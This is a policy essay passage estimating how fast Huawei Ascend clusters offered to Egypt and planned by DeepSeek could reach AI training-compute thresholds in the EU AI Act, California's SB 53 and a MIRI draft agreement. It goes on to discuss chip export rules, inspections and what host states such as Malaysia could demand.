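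The time a cluster needs to reach a threshold is the number of operations divided by the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Huawei offered Egypt 1,408 chips of the 950 series for training. In September 2025 it announced that these would perform 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that, which is normal for a well-run Nvidia cluster, together they perform about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. The table also includes the 160,000 chips that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia, under the same assumptions:

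| Operations | Where the threshold appears | 1,408 chips | 160,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft agreement | 21 days | 4 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 206 days | 43 hours |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 5.6 years | 18 days |

The training times estimated for Egypt are probably too short. Many developers still do much of their training with 16-bit numbers, which would roughly halve the speed and turn 206 days into more than a year. A new team on unfamiliar hardware might not reach 40 per cent, and other ministries would want to use the machines.

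Egypt could eventually train a model that crossed the EU's threshold. Crossing California's would take more than five years, and nobody would spend that long on a model that would be obsolete well before it was finished. The EU's rules would not directly bind Egypt unless somebody offered the model in Europe.

The big Ascend clusters in China matter far more for rules on the largest training runs than the small ones Huawei has offered abroad. Egypt's cluster would need most of a year to do what DeepSeek's planned cluster could do in two days. An agreement that covered China but not Egypt would miss very little frontier training, at least until Huawei exports many more chips.

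### What a training threshold misses

Most of what the Egyptian government might do with the machines would stay far below any of these thresholds. If finding and matching one face takes 10¹¹ operations, a generous allowance, the system could process about 12,000 pictures of every person on Earth before it had used 10²⁵ operations. Those operations would not count anyway, because the laws count only the operations used to train a model.

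The same is true of inference, the running of a finished model to answer questions or write code. A state could train no models and still use thousands of copies of somebody else's for propaganda or breaking into computers. Two of the three clusters in Huawei's bid were for running trained models.

Downloaded models are an even bigger gap. Developers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token of text. By this rule, Alibaba used about 7 × 10²⁴ operations to train Qwen3-32B, the base of Singapore's national model, which is already below the EU's threshold. AI Singapore's further training on 100 billion tokens added only about 2 × 10²² operations. The 1,408 chips in Huawei's bid could have done that further training in less than ten hours.

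A lower threshold would not help much. To catch ten hours of work on 1,408 chips, inspectors would have to watch many ordinary companies and universities, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate limits could expose private information and concentrate power. Governments can instead regulate how AI is used. The EU's AI Act, for example, restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, whatever the size of the model. But inspectors would find such a rule much harder to check from power readings than a limit on training, because the computation is the same whether the system is recognising criminals or protesters. They would need to see the watch lists and talk to the people who run the system.

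### One supplier or two

Some people fear that a separate Chinese AI stack would put its users beyond the reach of any rules. Washington can attach conditions to chip exports while American companies dominate the market, but once buyers can turn to Huawei, Washington and Beijing may end up competing to impose fewer conditions. Armed drones are a discouraging precedent, because the United States loosened its export rules after China had taken much of the market.

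The opposite view is that the United States and China could bind all their customers if they agreed on rules, since each government can control its own chip companies. If both required the same inspections from every buyer, a country that refused would have no other source of advanced chips. Two governments could also negotiate faster than the 193 members of the UN. Customers would keep coming back, because chips fail and newer ones replace them. The nuclear suppliers achieved something like this in 1975, though they needed seven governments.

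The first view is right about 2026, when no common conditions exist and neither government has publicly proposed any for chip exports. But it assumes that American conditions amount to shared rules. A single dominant supplier can enforce conditions on its customers without accepting any itself, and its rival sees those conditions as part of an embargo. A Chinese government with its own chip exports would have more to offer in a negotiation and a reason to care whether its customers misused the chips.

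The second view depends on an agreement that each government would be tempted to break whenever a large order was at stake. The agreement would also require a fear that both governments share. The September dialogue suggests that both worry about serious AI incidents, and each would have reason to fear a terrorist group or a small state with a very powerful hacking model. China has much less reason to fear the surveillance systems that its own companies sell to customers abroad. A joint rule on large clusters therefore seems more likely than one on face recognition.

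Shared rules may be easier to agree on early. The Soviet Union accepted nuclear export rules before it had many exports to lose, and Huawei has not yet completed a known foreign sale of its advanced AI chips. But a company with almost no foreign customers has little leverage over them, so Beijing may prefer to wait until Huawei has a foreign market that it can use in bargaining.

Even a perfect agreement on chips would do little about models that people have already downloaded. Those models would keep running on existing chips, including chips in gaming computers that are unlikely to be counted under any export rule.

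### What host states could demand

Unlike either supplier, a host state controls the land, electricity connections, customs and courts on its territory, so it can require every large data centre there to register its chips and admit inspectors. It could apply the requirement to both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree.

So far, host countries' laws have tended to follow American demands. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship advanced AI chips of American origin. The rule helps Washington stop smuggling to China but does not cover Huawei's Ascend chips. Extending it to every maker's chips would be a small legal change and would give Malaysia a fuller record of the computing power that passes through its ports.

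A government may not want such a record to leave the country. Malaysia and Egypt are building national data centres partly to keep control of sensitive data, and foreign inspectors with network taps would be hard to reconcile with that aim. Officials who bought a surveillance system have even less reason to admit inspectors. Hosts are more likely to accept inspections if they get something in return, as many states did when they accepted nuclear inspections and received help with civilian reactors.

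Computing power is the obvious thing to offer. At the meeting in Barbados where Guterres made his call, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country access to a basic amount of computing power. The aim was fairness, but the pools would also make inspection easier, because a region's publicly funded chips would be in a few known places, with several governments watching one another.

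Countries that both sides are courting have the most bargaining power. Malaysia can offer land and power to American companies, belongs to WAICO, and is considering Huawei's chips for its national project. It could ask both suppliers to accept the same security conditions and to publish them. A poorer country is less able to insist and might do better in a group, and WAICO is at least open to all states. Its Council tries to decide by consensus but can otherwise decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present, if two-thirds of all members attend. WAICO has 38 members, so a meeting needs only 26 of them, and 18 could then pass a decision. China's customers could therefore outvote China on a proposal to register exported chips, although few governments that depend on Chinese loans and equipment would want to try.
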